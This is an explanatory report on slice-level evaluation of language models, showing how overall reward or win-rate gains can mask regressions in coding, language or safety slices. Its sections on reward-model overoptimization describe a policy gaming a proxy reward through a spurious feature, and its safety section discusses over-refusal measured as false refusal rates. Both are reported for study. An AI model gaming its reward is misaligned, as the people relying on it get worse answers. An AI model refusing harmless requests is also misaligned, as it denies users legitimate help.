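# Slice-level evaluation sets: finding regressions that an overall reward or win-rate gain hides

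## Slices, rewards and win rates: the basic ideas

Slice-level evaluation tests a language model on prompts sorted into labelled groups, called *slices*, such as coding requests, questions in Hindi or questions of fact. Each slice gets its own result in addition to the overall one. Developers can use these results to compare a new version of a model with the version it would replace. Training that raises the overall result can still make the model worse at some of the things people want from it, and a single average will not show this. A *regression* is a fall in quality from the old version to the new one, overall or within a slice.

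*BehaviorBox* (2025), a paper on automatically finding differences between language models, traces "slice finding", the search for groups of data on which a model does badly, to 2018 work by Chung and colleagues; most of the methods that followed dealt with image classification. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) criticizes today's model leaderboards because one aggregate score can hide differences between subject areas, groups of people and their purposes. The way developers train language models is another reason to look at slices as well as the average.

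### How a model comes to chase a score

A language model is first trained to predict text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models respond to the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, gives George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, an Arizona senator and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

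That further training usually starts with *supervised fine-tuning*. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers, each whole answer is scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This method needs a source of scores, but nobody has to write example answers. The model being trained is called the *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions, which here are tokens. Developers save copies of the policy during training. Each copy is a *checkpoint*, and any of them could become the released model.

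Training needs far more scores than anyone could pay people to give. Developers therefore ask people to compare a limited number of answers, then train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those preferences. The reward model's output becomes the score, and training on that score is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In mathematics and programming, a program that checks answers can often replace the reward model. In both cases, training maximises a *reward proxy*, a number that stands in for the quality people want.

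### Why a rising reward proves little

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the problem with a worked example that has one prompt and three possible answers. The proxy reward gives 60% of its weight to how acceptable an answer really is and 40% to a spurious feature, such as a confident tone.

| Answer | Chance of it before training | True acceptability | Spurious feature | Proxy reward |
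|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The proxy appears reliable on the answers the model normally gives, since A is better than B and scores higher. But it gives the highest reward to C, a poor answer that the model rarely gives.

How much damage C does depends on how hard the training pushes. Developers normally subtract from the reward a penalty for drifting away from the starting model (the *KL penalty*, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions lie apart). With a penalty of weight β, as Lambert derives, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

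$$\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where π₀ is the answer's probability before training and r its reward. Putting the table's numbers into this formula gives the following. Before training, the average reward is 0.55 and the average acceptability 0.74. At β = 0.05 they are 0.61 and 0.86, so training has helped, mostly by replacing B with A. At β = 0.005 the reward is up again, to 0.63, but acceptability has dropped to 0.55 because C now accounts for more than two thirds of the answers. With no penalty at all the policy gives only C, for a reward of 0.64 and an acceptability of 0.40. Anyone watching the reward alone would have seen three steps of steady improvement.

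Experiments show the same pattern. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human raters, trained a proxy on its labels, and tracked the gold score while optimising against the proxy. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) summarises the result: the proxy reward kept improving as the policy moved away from its starting point, while the gold score peaked and then fell. Because the gold model was itself a stand-in, the experiment is limited as evidence about human opinion. Lambert also reports that Bai and colleagues (2022) split a set of preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used only one of the two to train the policy. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on that reward model stopped carrying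 over to the other.

This differs from overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones of the same kind. Here, as Lambert points out, the policy does get better at what the proxy measures, including on new prompts. Scoring held-out prompts with the same reward model therefore does not solve the problem.

Optimizing an imperfect proxy can be harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest example, a proxy that equals true quality plus a constant. Every score is off, but the ranking is still correct, so picking the top-scoring answer does no harm. The paper also cites work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) on choosing among sampled answers. They found that as the reward rises, true quality can improve throughout, decline from the start, rise and then fall, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions. A rising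 reward curve is compatible with all four patterns, so telling them apart requires a separate measure of quality. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly calls for human judgements on held-out material, adversarial prompts and safety tests before trusting the final system.

### One evaluation from start to end

For open-ended answers, one common outside check is a head-to-head comparison between the old model and the new one. The team chooses a fixed set of prompts that were not used in training and gives each prompt its label before either model answers it. Both models then answer every prompt with the same decoding settings, which control how each next token is chosen and how much randomness is allowed. A *judge*, which may be a person, a program or another language model following written instructions, compares the two answers to each prompt and records a win for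 the new model, a loss or a tie.

Model judges can favour an answer because of where it stands in the pair. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a common-sense remedy: the judge sees each pair twice, with the order swapped, and a model wins only if it wins both times. Everything else counts as a tie. The *win rate* is then

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{\text{wins} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{wins} + \text{ties} + \text{losses}}.$$

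Suppose that on 150 coding prompts the new model wins 51 times, ties 24 times and loses 75 times. If a tie counts as half a win, its win rate is (51 + 12) / 150 = 42%. This is a loss, because two equally good models would come out at 50%.

Counting a tie as half a win is a convention that not everyone follows. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, defines the win rate as the fraction of outputs that the judge or a human prefers, and doesn't mention ties. The choice can change how a result looks. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a blind comparison of a policy after reinforcement learning with the policy it started from. The majority of human annotators preferred the trained policy on 50.7% of prompts and the starting one on 8.7%. Counting only wins gives a win rate of 50.7%, which could suggest that the annotators had no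 overall preference, but counting ties as half gives 71%. The majority of the model judges gave 63.3% wins and 23.3% ties, or 75% with ties as half. Counting ties this way therefore reduces the gap between people and models from nearly thirteen points to four. The paper treats the comparison as a rough check because it was small and the annotators were not experts. From here on, win rates in this report count a tie as half a win.

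A win rate only compares two models. A 42% win rate on coding does not mean that 42% of the programs run, and a new model could score 42% against an excellent predecessor and still write good code. The win rate also ignores how much better the winning answer is, so an answer that is slightly nicer to read counts as much as one that is right where the old model's answer was dangerously wrong.

The judge is another source of error. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) defines win rate as the probability that the target model's answer beats its opponent's. The paper checks a model judge against human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers, and treats those preferences as the true verdicts. The model judge's raw estimate can be biased, so the paper corrects it with a small set of human-labelled comparisons. A later section discusses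 whether the bias is the same in every slice.

The team averages the judgements for all prompts to get the overall win rate, then groups the same judgements by label and averages within each group. This second step needs only the labels, with no new answers or judging.

### The running example

The later sections use one invented evaluation as a running example. It compares a new checkpoint with the model now in use on 1,000 prompts, each with exactly one label.

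| Slice | Prompts | Points for the new model | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 700 | 420 | 60% |
| Coding | 150 | 63 | 42% |
| Non-English | 100 | 44 | 44% |
| Factual | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| **All prompts** | **1,000** | **547** | **54.7%** |

The bottom row shows a modest overall improvement for the new checkpoint, but the rows above it show that the checkpoint is better at chat and worse in every other category the team labelled. Both results are computed correctly from the same 1,000 judgements. They differ because chat supplies 70% of the prompts, as the next section explains in full. The section on sample size takes up the serious question of how far to trust a 40% win rate based on 50 prompts.

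The four labels are crude because they mix kinds of task with a language, so a request in Hindi to fix a program could go in two rows. Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, define a "capability slice" much more tightly, as a group of test items that share four properties: the information the model has to work from, the task, the operations needed to solve it, and the form the answer must take. They argue for working at this level because a whole benchmark covers too many different things to locate a weakness, while a single item is too noisy to trust.

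Labelling the form of the answer helped explain a 47% relative drop on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, after further pretraining that had improved results on nearly every other benchmark. The model was often reaching the right answer and then failing to stop writing, because of a fault in the training setup. A low slice result is therefore evidence of a regression in what the model delivers, but it does not by itself show which ability, if any, the model has lost.

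### Why teams watch an average anyway

People still rely on the bottom row because a training run produces many checkpoints and somebody has to choose between them. In his lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Lambert says that benchmark numbers settle every training decision in his course on the subject, from the mix of data to which checkpoint ships.

An average is cheap enough to compute repeatedly. The running example takes 2,000 answers and, with each pair judged in both orders, 2,000 calls to a model judge, with no human raters. Some evaluations cost much more, and the same lecture cites a figure of over $100,000 for an in-depth run of a modern suite that tests models as agents on long tasks with tools. An average is also fairly stable. A model that samples its answers with some randomness will score a little differently each time, and Olmo 3's developers measured this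 variation by running benchmarks three times on each of 14 models, including their own open model. The standard deviation ranged from 0.22 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, to 1.48 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. On AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark with a model judge, it was 1.24. Averaging over more attempts reduces the variation further, but a slice of 50 prompts gets much less of that benefit than the full 1,000.

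Perhaps the strongest attraction of an overall win rate is that it ranks checkpoints with one number. If one checkpoint scores 45% on coding and 41% on non-English prompts, and another scores the reverse, a team comparing them by slice has to decide which loss matters more. With the overall win rate, the team can skip that decision, because each slice is weighted by however many of its prompts happen to be in the set.

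## How an average can rise while its parts fall

Because prompt shares set the weights, an overall win rate's distance from 50% splits exactly into one piece per slice. Suppose each prompt belongs to exactly one slice, slice *s* holds a share $w_s$ of the prompts, and its score changes by $\Delta_s$ from the old model to the new one. The change in the average is then

$$\Delta_{\text{overall}} = \sum_s w_s\,\Delta_s .$$

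For a win rate, $\Delta_s$ is the slice's distance from 50%. The running example works out as follows.

| Slice | Share of prompts | Change (points) | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 70% | +10 | +7.0 |
| Coding | 15% | −8 | −1.2 |
| Non-English | 10% | −6 | −0.6 |
| Factual | 5% | −10 | −0.5 |
| **All prompts** | **100%** | | **+4.7** |

The gain in chat and the loss on factual questions are the same size, but chat counts fourteen times as much in the average. This is called *masking*, when both models get the same mix of prompts and gains in some slices outweigh losses in others. The new model could do much worse on the slices where it lost ground and still win overall. If it lost all 50 factual comparisons, its overall win rate would still be 52.7%. With chat at 60%, the combined win rate on the other three slices would have to fall to about 27% before the overall win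 rate fell to 50%.

Chat makes up 70% of the prompts, but it may matter more or less than that to users. If the four slices are weighted equally, the same 1,000 judgements give a win rate of 46.5%, a loss. *Who Defines "Best"?* describes an interface that lets users pick slices of a public arena's prompts, set their weights and see how the ranking of models changes.

The weights can decide whether the same behaviour raises or lowers the average. In *The Neighbour's Label*, Amini, Chapariniya and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict what kind of turn comes next in a dialogue. They deliberately showed the models labelled examples from the dialogue under test. Copying the previous turn's label is right when the next turn is of the same kind and wrong when the kind changes. Two 7-billion-parameter models gained on the repeats and lost on the changes in all eight combinations of model,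 dialogue collection and sample, though some individual effects could not be distinguished from zero. Overall accuracy moved only between −5 and +4 points. Repeats make up 13.5% of turns in one collection and 23.2% in the other. Weighting the effects on one of the models, Qwen, by those shares gives a net loss on the first collection and a net gain on the second (−0.48 and +0.18 in the log probability of the right label).

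### Breaking one part at a time

In *Layer-Isolated Evaluation*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) tested how much a total reveals about a known fault. Their system is an agent that takes food and drink orders, with a good deal of ordinary code around its language model. They sorted 238 test cases into slices, mostly one for each component of that code, and the healthy system passed every case. The component tests never call the language model, so the same code always gives the same result. They then disabled seven components, one at a time, and re-ran the tests.

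| Component disabled | Cases in its slice | Change in its slice (points) | Change overall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope filter | 11 | −36.4 | −1.7 |
| Intent signals | 20 | −25.0 | −4.2 |
| Escalation rule | 16 | −50.0 | −4.6 |
| Defence scan | 19 | −63.2 | −5.0 |
| Request rewriting | 15 | −80.0 | −5.9 |
| Splitting requests into sub-goals | 11 | −90.9 | −5.9 |
| Matching words to menu items | 21 | −95.2 | −26.5 |

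The weighted sum accounts for these totals. The defence slice holds 19 of the 238 cases, and 19/238 × 63.2 is 5.0 points, which is the entire overall loss. Disabling the escalation rule cost 8 cases in its own slice, or 3.4 points, and 3 more cases in one other slice made up the rest. (The paper's conclusion gives the overall falls as 3 to 8 points, which doesn't match its own results.)

Zhang and colleagues concede that breaking a component was bound to make its own tests fail. The small change in the total, which they present as the discovery, was nearly as inevitable, because a slice with 19 of 238 cases can't move the total by more than 8 points even if every case in it fails. When they repeated the experiment with only 16 cases, on a version of the agent for Starbucks in Singapore, the same faults moved the total by 6 to 38 points.

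The damage mostly stayed in the disabled component's slice, which was the worst hit in five of the seven runs and among the worst three in all seven. Disabling menu matching changed the most slices, nine, because several other components depend on it. However, the researchers invented all seven faults. When they reintroduced two real bugs from the project's history, no slice's score changed, because no test covered the affected behaviour.

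Their design also can't show a gain in one slice hiding a fall in another, because every slice started at 100% and none could rise. The total therefore dropped every time. Training a language model usually produces gains somewhere, and a small gain elsewhere would have been enough to turn the 1.7-point fall into an overall improvement.

### What a fixed set of prompts guarantees

The average can't rise if every slice falls, provided the prompt set is fixed, each prompt belongs to exactly one slice, and the average is a plain mean. The change in the average is the sum of $w_s\Delta_s$ over all slices. The shares $w_s$ are positive, so if every $\Delta_s$ is negative, the sum is negative too.

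Since the shares add up to 1, the overall change can't exceed the change in the slice that improved most. A rise of 4.7 points therefore guarantees that at least one slice rose by 4.7 points or more, but you can't tell from the overall change which slice that was or how many others fell.

If slices overlap, the overall average can rise even when every slice falls. Suppose an evaluation set has two slices, coding and Hindi, and contains 40 English coding prompts, 40 Hindi chat prompts and 20 Hindi coding prompts. A new model gains 5 points on each of the first two groups and loses 15 on the Hindi coding prompts. The coding and Hindi slices each fall by 1.7 points, but the average over all 100 prompts rises by 1 point. This happens because the 20 Hindi coding prompts count in both slices but only once in the overall average. A team that gives prompts several labels can still interpret each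 slice's score, but it can't combine those scores to get the overall average.

### Simpson's reversal

Masking needs at least one slice to improve. If the two models answer different mixes of prompts, the average can rise even when no slice improves. Here are two models' success rates on chat and coding:

| Slice | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 70% of 500 prompts | 66% of 900 prompts |
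| Coding | 40% of 500 prompts | 35% of 100 prompts |
| **All prompts** | **55.0%** | **62.9%** |

The new model scores lower than the old one on both chat and coding, but 7.9 points higher overall. Both models score higher on chat than on coding, and nine tenths of the new model's prompts were chat. This is *Simpson's reversal*, in which the average moves in the opposite direction from every slice. It happens here because the two models were tested on different mixes of prompts.

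The weighted sum needs a second part to cover this case. Write $a_s$ for a model's score on slice *s*. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{overall}} = \sum_s w_s^{\text{old}}\left(a_s^{\text{new}} - a_s^{\text{old}}\right) + \sum_s \left(w_s^{\text{new}} - w_s^{\text{old}}\right) a_s^{\text{new}} .$$

The left-hand sum measures the change within slices, which here is 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × (−5) = −4.5 points. The right-hand sum measures the effect of the change in mix, which is 0.4 × 66 − 0.4 × 35 = +12.4 points. The total is +7.9 points. Weighting the left-hand sum by the new model's mix instead changes the two parts slightly, to −4.1 and +12.0.

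Scoring both models on the same mix removes the reversal. With half chat and half coding, the old model scores 55.0% and the new one 50.5%. With 90% chat and 10% coding, they score 67.0% and 62.9%. The new model scores between 4 and 5 points lower on any common mix, consistent with the earlier proof. Reweighting makes the comparison less precise, however, because at equal weights half of the new model's score depends on only 100 coding prompts.

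The best-known real case comes from university admissions. In the autumn of 1973, the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants (Buyl and De Bie, 2022, *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness*). Women had the higher acceptance rate in all but two of the departments the paper shows, but more of the women had applied to departments that rejected most applicants. When Buyl and De Bie weight each department by its total number of applicants, women have the higher overall acceptance rate. The reversal is incomplete because of the two exceptions, but the mix of applications produces the gap in the same way.

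The overall figure is still meaningful. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay (2021) argue in *Simpson's Paradox* that either the combined figures or the separate ones can be the right guide, depending on the question. If chat really has grown to nine tenths of use, 62.9% is a fair estimate of how often the new model now satisfies users. But the old model would have satisfied those same users 67% of the time, and a team deciding whether to replace it needs that comparison.

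### A reported paradox that turns out to be masking

People often use "Simpson's paradox" for any disagreement between a total and its parts. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay define it more strictly. Of the 27 ways they list in which two groups and their total can compare, they count only those where both groups favour the same side and the total either favours the other side or shows no difference. This excludes every case where the two groups favour opposite sides.

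This definition settles a claim in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das, 2026), a study that trained three small open models to avoid gender bias and checked what happened to other biases. The study used *direct preference optimization*, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The data came from BBQ, a set of 58,492 multiple-choice questions about nine attributes such as age, religion and physical appearance. One question describes parents choosing between a male and a female preschool teacher and asks who is a good teacher. Half of BBQ's questions are ambiguous like this one, and the right answer is that nobody can tell. The other half add facts that determine the answer.

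The researchers trained the models on 7,694 pairs made from 3,847 gender questions, and tested them before and after training. Overall accuracy rose for every attribute in every model, but for physical appearance, it rose on one half of the questions and fell on the other.

| Model | Ambiguous questions | Questions with enough facts | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.8% → 77.8% | 47.3% → 72.5% | 68.7% → 75.1% |
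| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6% → 43.3% | 68.0% → 88.2% | 62.8% → 65.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.1% → 85.7% | 66.9% → 75.6% | 77.5% → 80.7% |

The results from Paraschou and colleagues show masking, where a gain in one half of the questions hides a loss in the other, although the paper describes them as in line with Simpson's paradox. The paradox would require accuracy to fall in both halves while the total rose. No attribute did this, because accuracy on the questions with enough facts rose for every attribute in all three models. The losses in the other half are still real, and for physical appearance they are statistically clear in all three models.

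The design made a reversal almost impossible, because each attribute has equal numbers of the two kinds of question and the models answered the same questions before and after training. The mix of scored answers could change only because the scoring excludes answers in the wrong format. Before training, Mistral gave valid answers to 757 of the 788 ambiguous questions about appearance and 714 of the 788 others. After training, it gave 787 and 788. If the two kinds had counted equally both times, its gain would have been 7.1 points instead of the reported 6.5.

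Splitting by ambiguity alone would not have revealed the problem either. Averaged over the attributes, accuracy on ambiguous questions rose by 2.8 points for Mistral and 3.7 for Llama. Most of that gain came from two sets of gender questions, one of which the models were trained on. Without them, the gains shrink to 1.1 and 0.3 points. A few other figures in the study need care. For Qwen on transgender identity, the two halves do not average to the printed total, though the figures for physical appearance do add up.

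### Where prompt mixes drift apart

Running both models on the same fixed set rules out Simpson's reversal, but many of the numbers people use to compare models do not come from such a set.

The mix of requests can easily change in live traffic. If a team compares the old model's user ratings from June with the new model's from September, any change in what people asked for can affect the difference in average ratings. A new model that is better known for casual conversation may also attract more of it. Randomly assigning each request to one of the two models over the same period keeps the mixes similar.

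Public preference arenas such as Chatbot Arena have a similar problem because visitors type their own prompts. Each model is judged only on the prompts from its own match-ups, and a model that joins late misses all earlier prompts. *Who Defines "Best"?* analyses 135,634 Chatbot Arena votes on 53 models, cast over about three months in 2025. Around 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software. More than 1,000 prompts were only greetings, and voters still picked a winner in 79% of them. Such arbitrary choices pull a model's win rate towards 50%, so the win rate depends partly on how many greetings the model happened to receive.

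The reward curve from training is perhaps the least obvious case, because the mix of tasks can change even when the training data stays the same. Many developers use GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. If every answer gets the same reward, there is nothing to compare, so many training runs discard the prompt and draw another. According to *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (Raj, Malik and colleagues, 2026), a task's share of the prompts kept is proportional to its share of the prompts supplied, times the fraction of its prompts whose answers earned different rewards.

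Suppose a training run keeps only prompts that give mixed rewards. Chat and coding each supply half the prompts, and 80% of the prompts in each give mixed rewards, so chat makes up half of the kept prompts. Once the policy has nearly mastered chat, perhaps only 20% of chat prompts give mixed rewards while coding stays at 80%, and chat's share falls to a fifth. If the average reward on kept prompts has meanwhile risen from 0.70 to 0.75 for chat and from 0.40 to 0.45 for coding, the logged average still falls from 0.55 to 0.51. A team that relied on the logged average might discard a better checkpoint.

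The shifts in real runs can be large. *DLER* (2025) describes training models to reason more briefly, with 16 sampled answers per prompt. At the start, nearly half of the prompts had no rewarded answer, mostly because the answers ran past the length limit. Later, all 16 answers earned the reward on close to 40% of the prompts in the batch. A filter that drops both kinds of prompt removes mainly hard prompts early on and many easy ones later.

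*ReNCE* (2026) keeps only prompts on which at least half of the sampled answers are wrong, and permanently removes any prompt that the policy gets right more than 80% of the time. The average success rate on the kept prompts can therefore never exceed 50%, however good the policy becomes. Keeping a record of the discarded prompts would let a team undo this distortion. Raj and colleagues could not work out the true mix of their runs because their logs did not identify the discarded groups.

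### When the score itself chooses the prompts

A reversal can happen even on a fixed set of prompts if the score is not a plain mean over them, as with a win rate that discards ties. Suppose two candidate models each face the same old model on the same 100 chat and 100 coding prompts.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Chat: wins, losses, ties | 18, 2, 80 | 17, 3, 80 |
| Coding: wins, losses, ties | 48, 32, 20 | 11, 9, 80 |
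| Chat win rate without ties | 90% | 85% |
| Coding win rate without ties | 60% | 55% |
| **Overall win rate without ties** | **66%** | **70%** |
| **Overall win rate, ties as half** | **58%** | **54%** |

Candidate A does better in both slices, but B leads overall when ties are excluded. Most of A's decided comparisons are in coding, where both candidates win less often, while B's are split evenly between the slices. Counting each tie as half a win keeps all 200 prompts in the score and puts A ahead again.

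The number of ties also depends on the judge. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark with a model judge, ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of prompts when the judge's setup changed to "label-only". A win rate that excludes ties would have covered about 82% of the prompts under the first setup and 57% under the second.

*Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) examines several widely used scores that divide one total by another. Accuracy weights every example equally because each adds exactly 1 to the denominator. *Precision* is the share of a model's positive calls that are correct, so its denominator is the number of positive calls the model makes. A model that makes more of them on hard material gives that material more weight in its own score. F1, which combines precision with the share of true cases found, has the same weakness.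 So does BLEU, which rates translations by how many word sequences they share with a reference. BLEU adds up matches and lengths over the whole test set before dividing, so longer translations count for more.

Yuan and colleagues focus mainly on training. Developers often optimise the average of a score computed on each example, then report the score computed over the whole set, and a model can improve on the average while getting worse on the whole-set score. For the Dice coefficient, a form of F1 for yes-or-no decisions, they prove that the per-example average ranks models exactly as accuracy would, so using it instead of accuracy has no benefit.

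Slices defined by something in the answer cause the same problem, even when the overall score is plain accuracy. On MATH, a set of 5,000 mathematics problems, the model that Raj and colleagues trained improved by 34.8 points. The model was also supposed to box its final answer. Before training, it boxed 55.2% of its answers, and 91.1% of those were right. After training, it boxed 91.6%, and 92.6% of those were right. If boxed and unboxed answers are treated as two slices, the increase in boxing accounts for 33.1 points of the gain and better accuracy among boxed answers for only 1.4. The problems were the same both times, but the mix of slices changed because it depended on the model's answers. Labels assigned from the prompt alone can't shift in this way. Raj and colleagues did not regrade the unboxed answers, so nobody knows how many were correct, or how much of the gain came from better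 mathematics.

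## Dividing prompts by task, language and safety category

Most of the work on a stratified set, one with a planned number of prompts in each slice, comes before any model answers a prompt. The team chooses the dimensions for dividing prompts, defines the labels, collects prompts, labels them, settles disagreements, checks coverage and freezes the set. The early choices are the hardest to repair because a team can correct a wrong label later but can't score a kind of prompt it never collected.

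### Choosing the dimensions

The running example mixes tasks and languages in one list of labels, so a Hindi request to fix a program fits two of them. Recording task and language as separate *dimensions* solves this, because the request is then coding on one and Hindi on the other. If every prompt has exactly one value on each dimension, the task slices together make up the whole set, and so do the language slices. The weighted sum from the previous section then works for tasks and for languages separately, but not for a mixture of the two.

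Some dimensions need several labels per prompt. Li and colleagues give each test item one task type but as many "solving operations" as its solution requires. One school mathematics question asks how many toy goats a child must buy for goats to make up 30% of her collection. It has four operation labels, including arithmetic and turning words into equations. A drop in the arithmetic slice's score could therefore come from another operation that its items also require. To limit this overlap, annotators label only the operations on the shortest path to the answer.

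Developers have published several such designs. To evaluate Llama 2, its open chat model of 2023, Meta collected over 4,000 prompts, roughly half of them single questions and half conversations of several turns. It divided them into factual questions, writing, language assistance, recommendations and dialogue, and reported win rates against ChatGPT by category. Meta acknowledged that the set had no coding or reasoning prompts, so the results could not have shown a loss in coding. However, one of the set's published examples is a percentage problem labelled as reasoning.

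The largest Llama 2 model beat ChatGPT on factual questions and lost to it on language assistance. Meta's researchers examined the factual result and found cases where both answers were correct and annotators had preferred Llama's style. They warned against reading that win rate as a measure of how often either model makes things up. A slice's label describes its prompts, but the judge may be rewarding something other than the skill those prompts are meant to test.

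For Llama 3, a year later, Meta used about 7,000 prompts in nine groups. Six were single-turn (English, reasoning, coding, Hindi, Spanish and Portuguese) and three were multi-turn (English, reasoning and coding). Meta judged the largest model roughly on par with GPT-4 overall. By group, it was ahead on multi-turn reasoning and coding, behind on the Hindi, Spanish and Portuguese prompts, and mostly within the margin of error elsewhere. The nine groups still mix tasks with languages in one list, so coding requests in Hindi have no group of their own.

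In Apple's 2025 evaluation of its own models, human graders compared answers across 13 kinds of task, such as summarization, rewriting and tool use. Apple reported wins, ties and losses for three groups of *locales* (a locale is a language as used in a particular country): US English, English elsewhere, and a pool of other languages that includes French, Japanese and Korean. Graders could mark down an answer for wording that a local user would find foreign, such as "soccer" in a reply to someone in Great Britain. A single English slice would have mixed these complaints with all other English results. Like any average, the result for the pool of other languages could hide a loss in Korean behind gains in French.

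### Defining the labels

Two people given only a label's name will rarely apply it in the same way. "Coding" could include explaining what a loop is, choosing a laptop for programming, or translating an error message into Spanish. A written definition needs a rule for such cases, for example that a prompt counts as coding only if a good answer must contain or analyse code. "Spanish" also needs a rule, because a user may write in English and ask for an email in Spanish. A team that cares about the language of both the prompt and the answer should record the two separately.

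Exclusion rules can be as useful as inclusion rules. Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, divided model abilities into 14 domains and 91 narrower skills, then used the scheme to label research papers. Their instructions include exclusions for engineering terms. "Attention" and "memory", for example, name both human abilities and parts of a computer system, and a labeller matching words alone would confuse the two.

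Testing definitions on real items also improves them. Li and colleagues drafted labelling instructions, had language models apply them to a sample of test items, then read the results and rewrote the instructions wherever the labels were wrong. They repeated this over several rounds. One common error was to confuse the task an item sets with the operations needed to solve it. The instructions also had to specify that labels should record the scoring rule the benchmark actually applies, which may differ from the one a sensible human marker would use.

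### Translated prompts, native prompts and script

The quickest way to get prompts in a new language is to translate existing ones. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes a joint test in which government-backed institutes took questions from three existing benchmarks and translated or checked them in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Because every language has the same questions, a difference in results between Telugu and English can't come from subject matter, though it can still come from a poor translation.

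Translated prompts may not resemble what people type. Apple's raters found them unnatural, so the company collected hundreds of prompts in each supported language from native speakers. The *Robust Assessment Standard* from MLCommons, a nonprofit association that runs AI benchmarks, describes a similar problem in safety testing. MLCommons' main suppliers had relied on machine translation, so it commissioned Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation, to write Hindi prompts about hate and sex-related crimes. For later work on Asian languages, MLCommons has native speakers check that the prompts reflect local concerns, and it adapts the hazard categories to each region.

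Translated and native prompts should therefore be separate slices of the same language. Training on machine-translated examples could easily make a model better at translated Hindi without helping it with the Hindi that people write. If the win rate were 58% on translated prompts and 42% on native ones, a Hindi slice with equal numbers of each would have a 50% win rate, which looks like no change. Meta's safety tests for Llama 3 combined prompts from native speakers with some translated from English. This is a reasonable way to get enough prompts, but it can hide a difference like this one unless someone records where each prompt came from.

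Script needs a separate label for similar reasons. Many people type Hindi in Latin letters instead of Devanagari, the usual Hindi script. For example, a request might begin "mujhe ek email likhna hai" ("I have to write an email"). The model receives different tokens for this than for the same sentence in Devanagari, and it learned them from different training texts, so an improvement in one script may not carry over to the other.

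A program can determine a prompt's script from its characters, but identifying the language is harder. When Meta ran a standard language identification tool over Llama 2's training data, the tool left 8.38% of it unidentified, partly because some of it was program code. Short prompts in romanised Hindi, or in Hindi mixed with English, are even harder for such a tool to identify. A team that uses one to select Hindi prompts may get a slice almost entirely in Devanagari without noticing.

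### Harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes

Safety prompts are usually divided by *hazard category*, the kind of harm that a bad answer could contribute to. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) presents an MLCommons benchmark with 12 categories. Four cover violent crime, nonviolent crime, sex-related crime and the sexual exploitation of children. The other eight are hate, defamation, privacy, intellectual property, sexual content, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons, and specialised advice on elections, money, health or law. The boundaries are partly a matter of choice. The earlier MLCommons list that Meta used for Llama 3 had 13 categories because elections had their own. A loss on election prompts would be easier to see in that separate category than in a slice that also covers medical and legal advice.

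According to MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI*, the first release had over 24,000 prompts, or about 2,000 per hazard on average. MLCommons publishes a grade for each hazard and an overall grade for the systems it tests in English and French. The grades have only five levels, from Poor to Excellent, which suits a buyer choosing between products. A developer looking for regressions needs the underlying rates, because a model can get noticeably worse without its grade changing.

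AILuminate's prompts are designed to draw out harmful answers, and its evaluator marks each answer as violating the standard or not. A model that refused every request would have no violations. Detecting this requires a second slice for each hazard, made up of harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones. For example, a question about how to kill a frozen process on a server could be mistaken for one about violence, and a question about how to comfort a friend after a suicide attempt could be mistaken for a request for a suicide method.

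Meta built such pairs for Llama 3. Its harmful prompts measured the *violation rate*, the share of answers that broke its safety policy, and its borderline prompts measured the *false refusal rate*, the share of harmless requests that the model declined. One borderline prompt asks how to steal the spotlight from a friend. Meta used over 4,000 prompts of the two types together for each language or capability. The effect of adding Llama Guard 3, a smaller model that screens both requests and answers, shows why it needed both. These are relative changes for four of the eight languages reported:

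| Language | Change in violations | Change in false refusals |
|---|---|---|
| English | −86% | +102% |
| Hindi | −71% | +62% |
| French | −59% | +29% |
| Thai | −51% | +39% |

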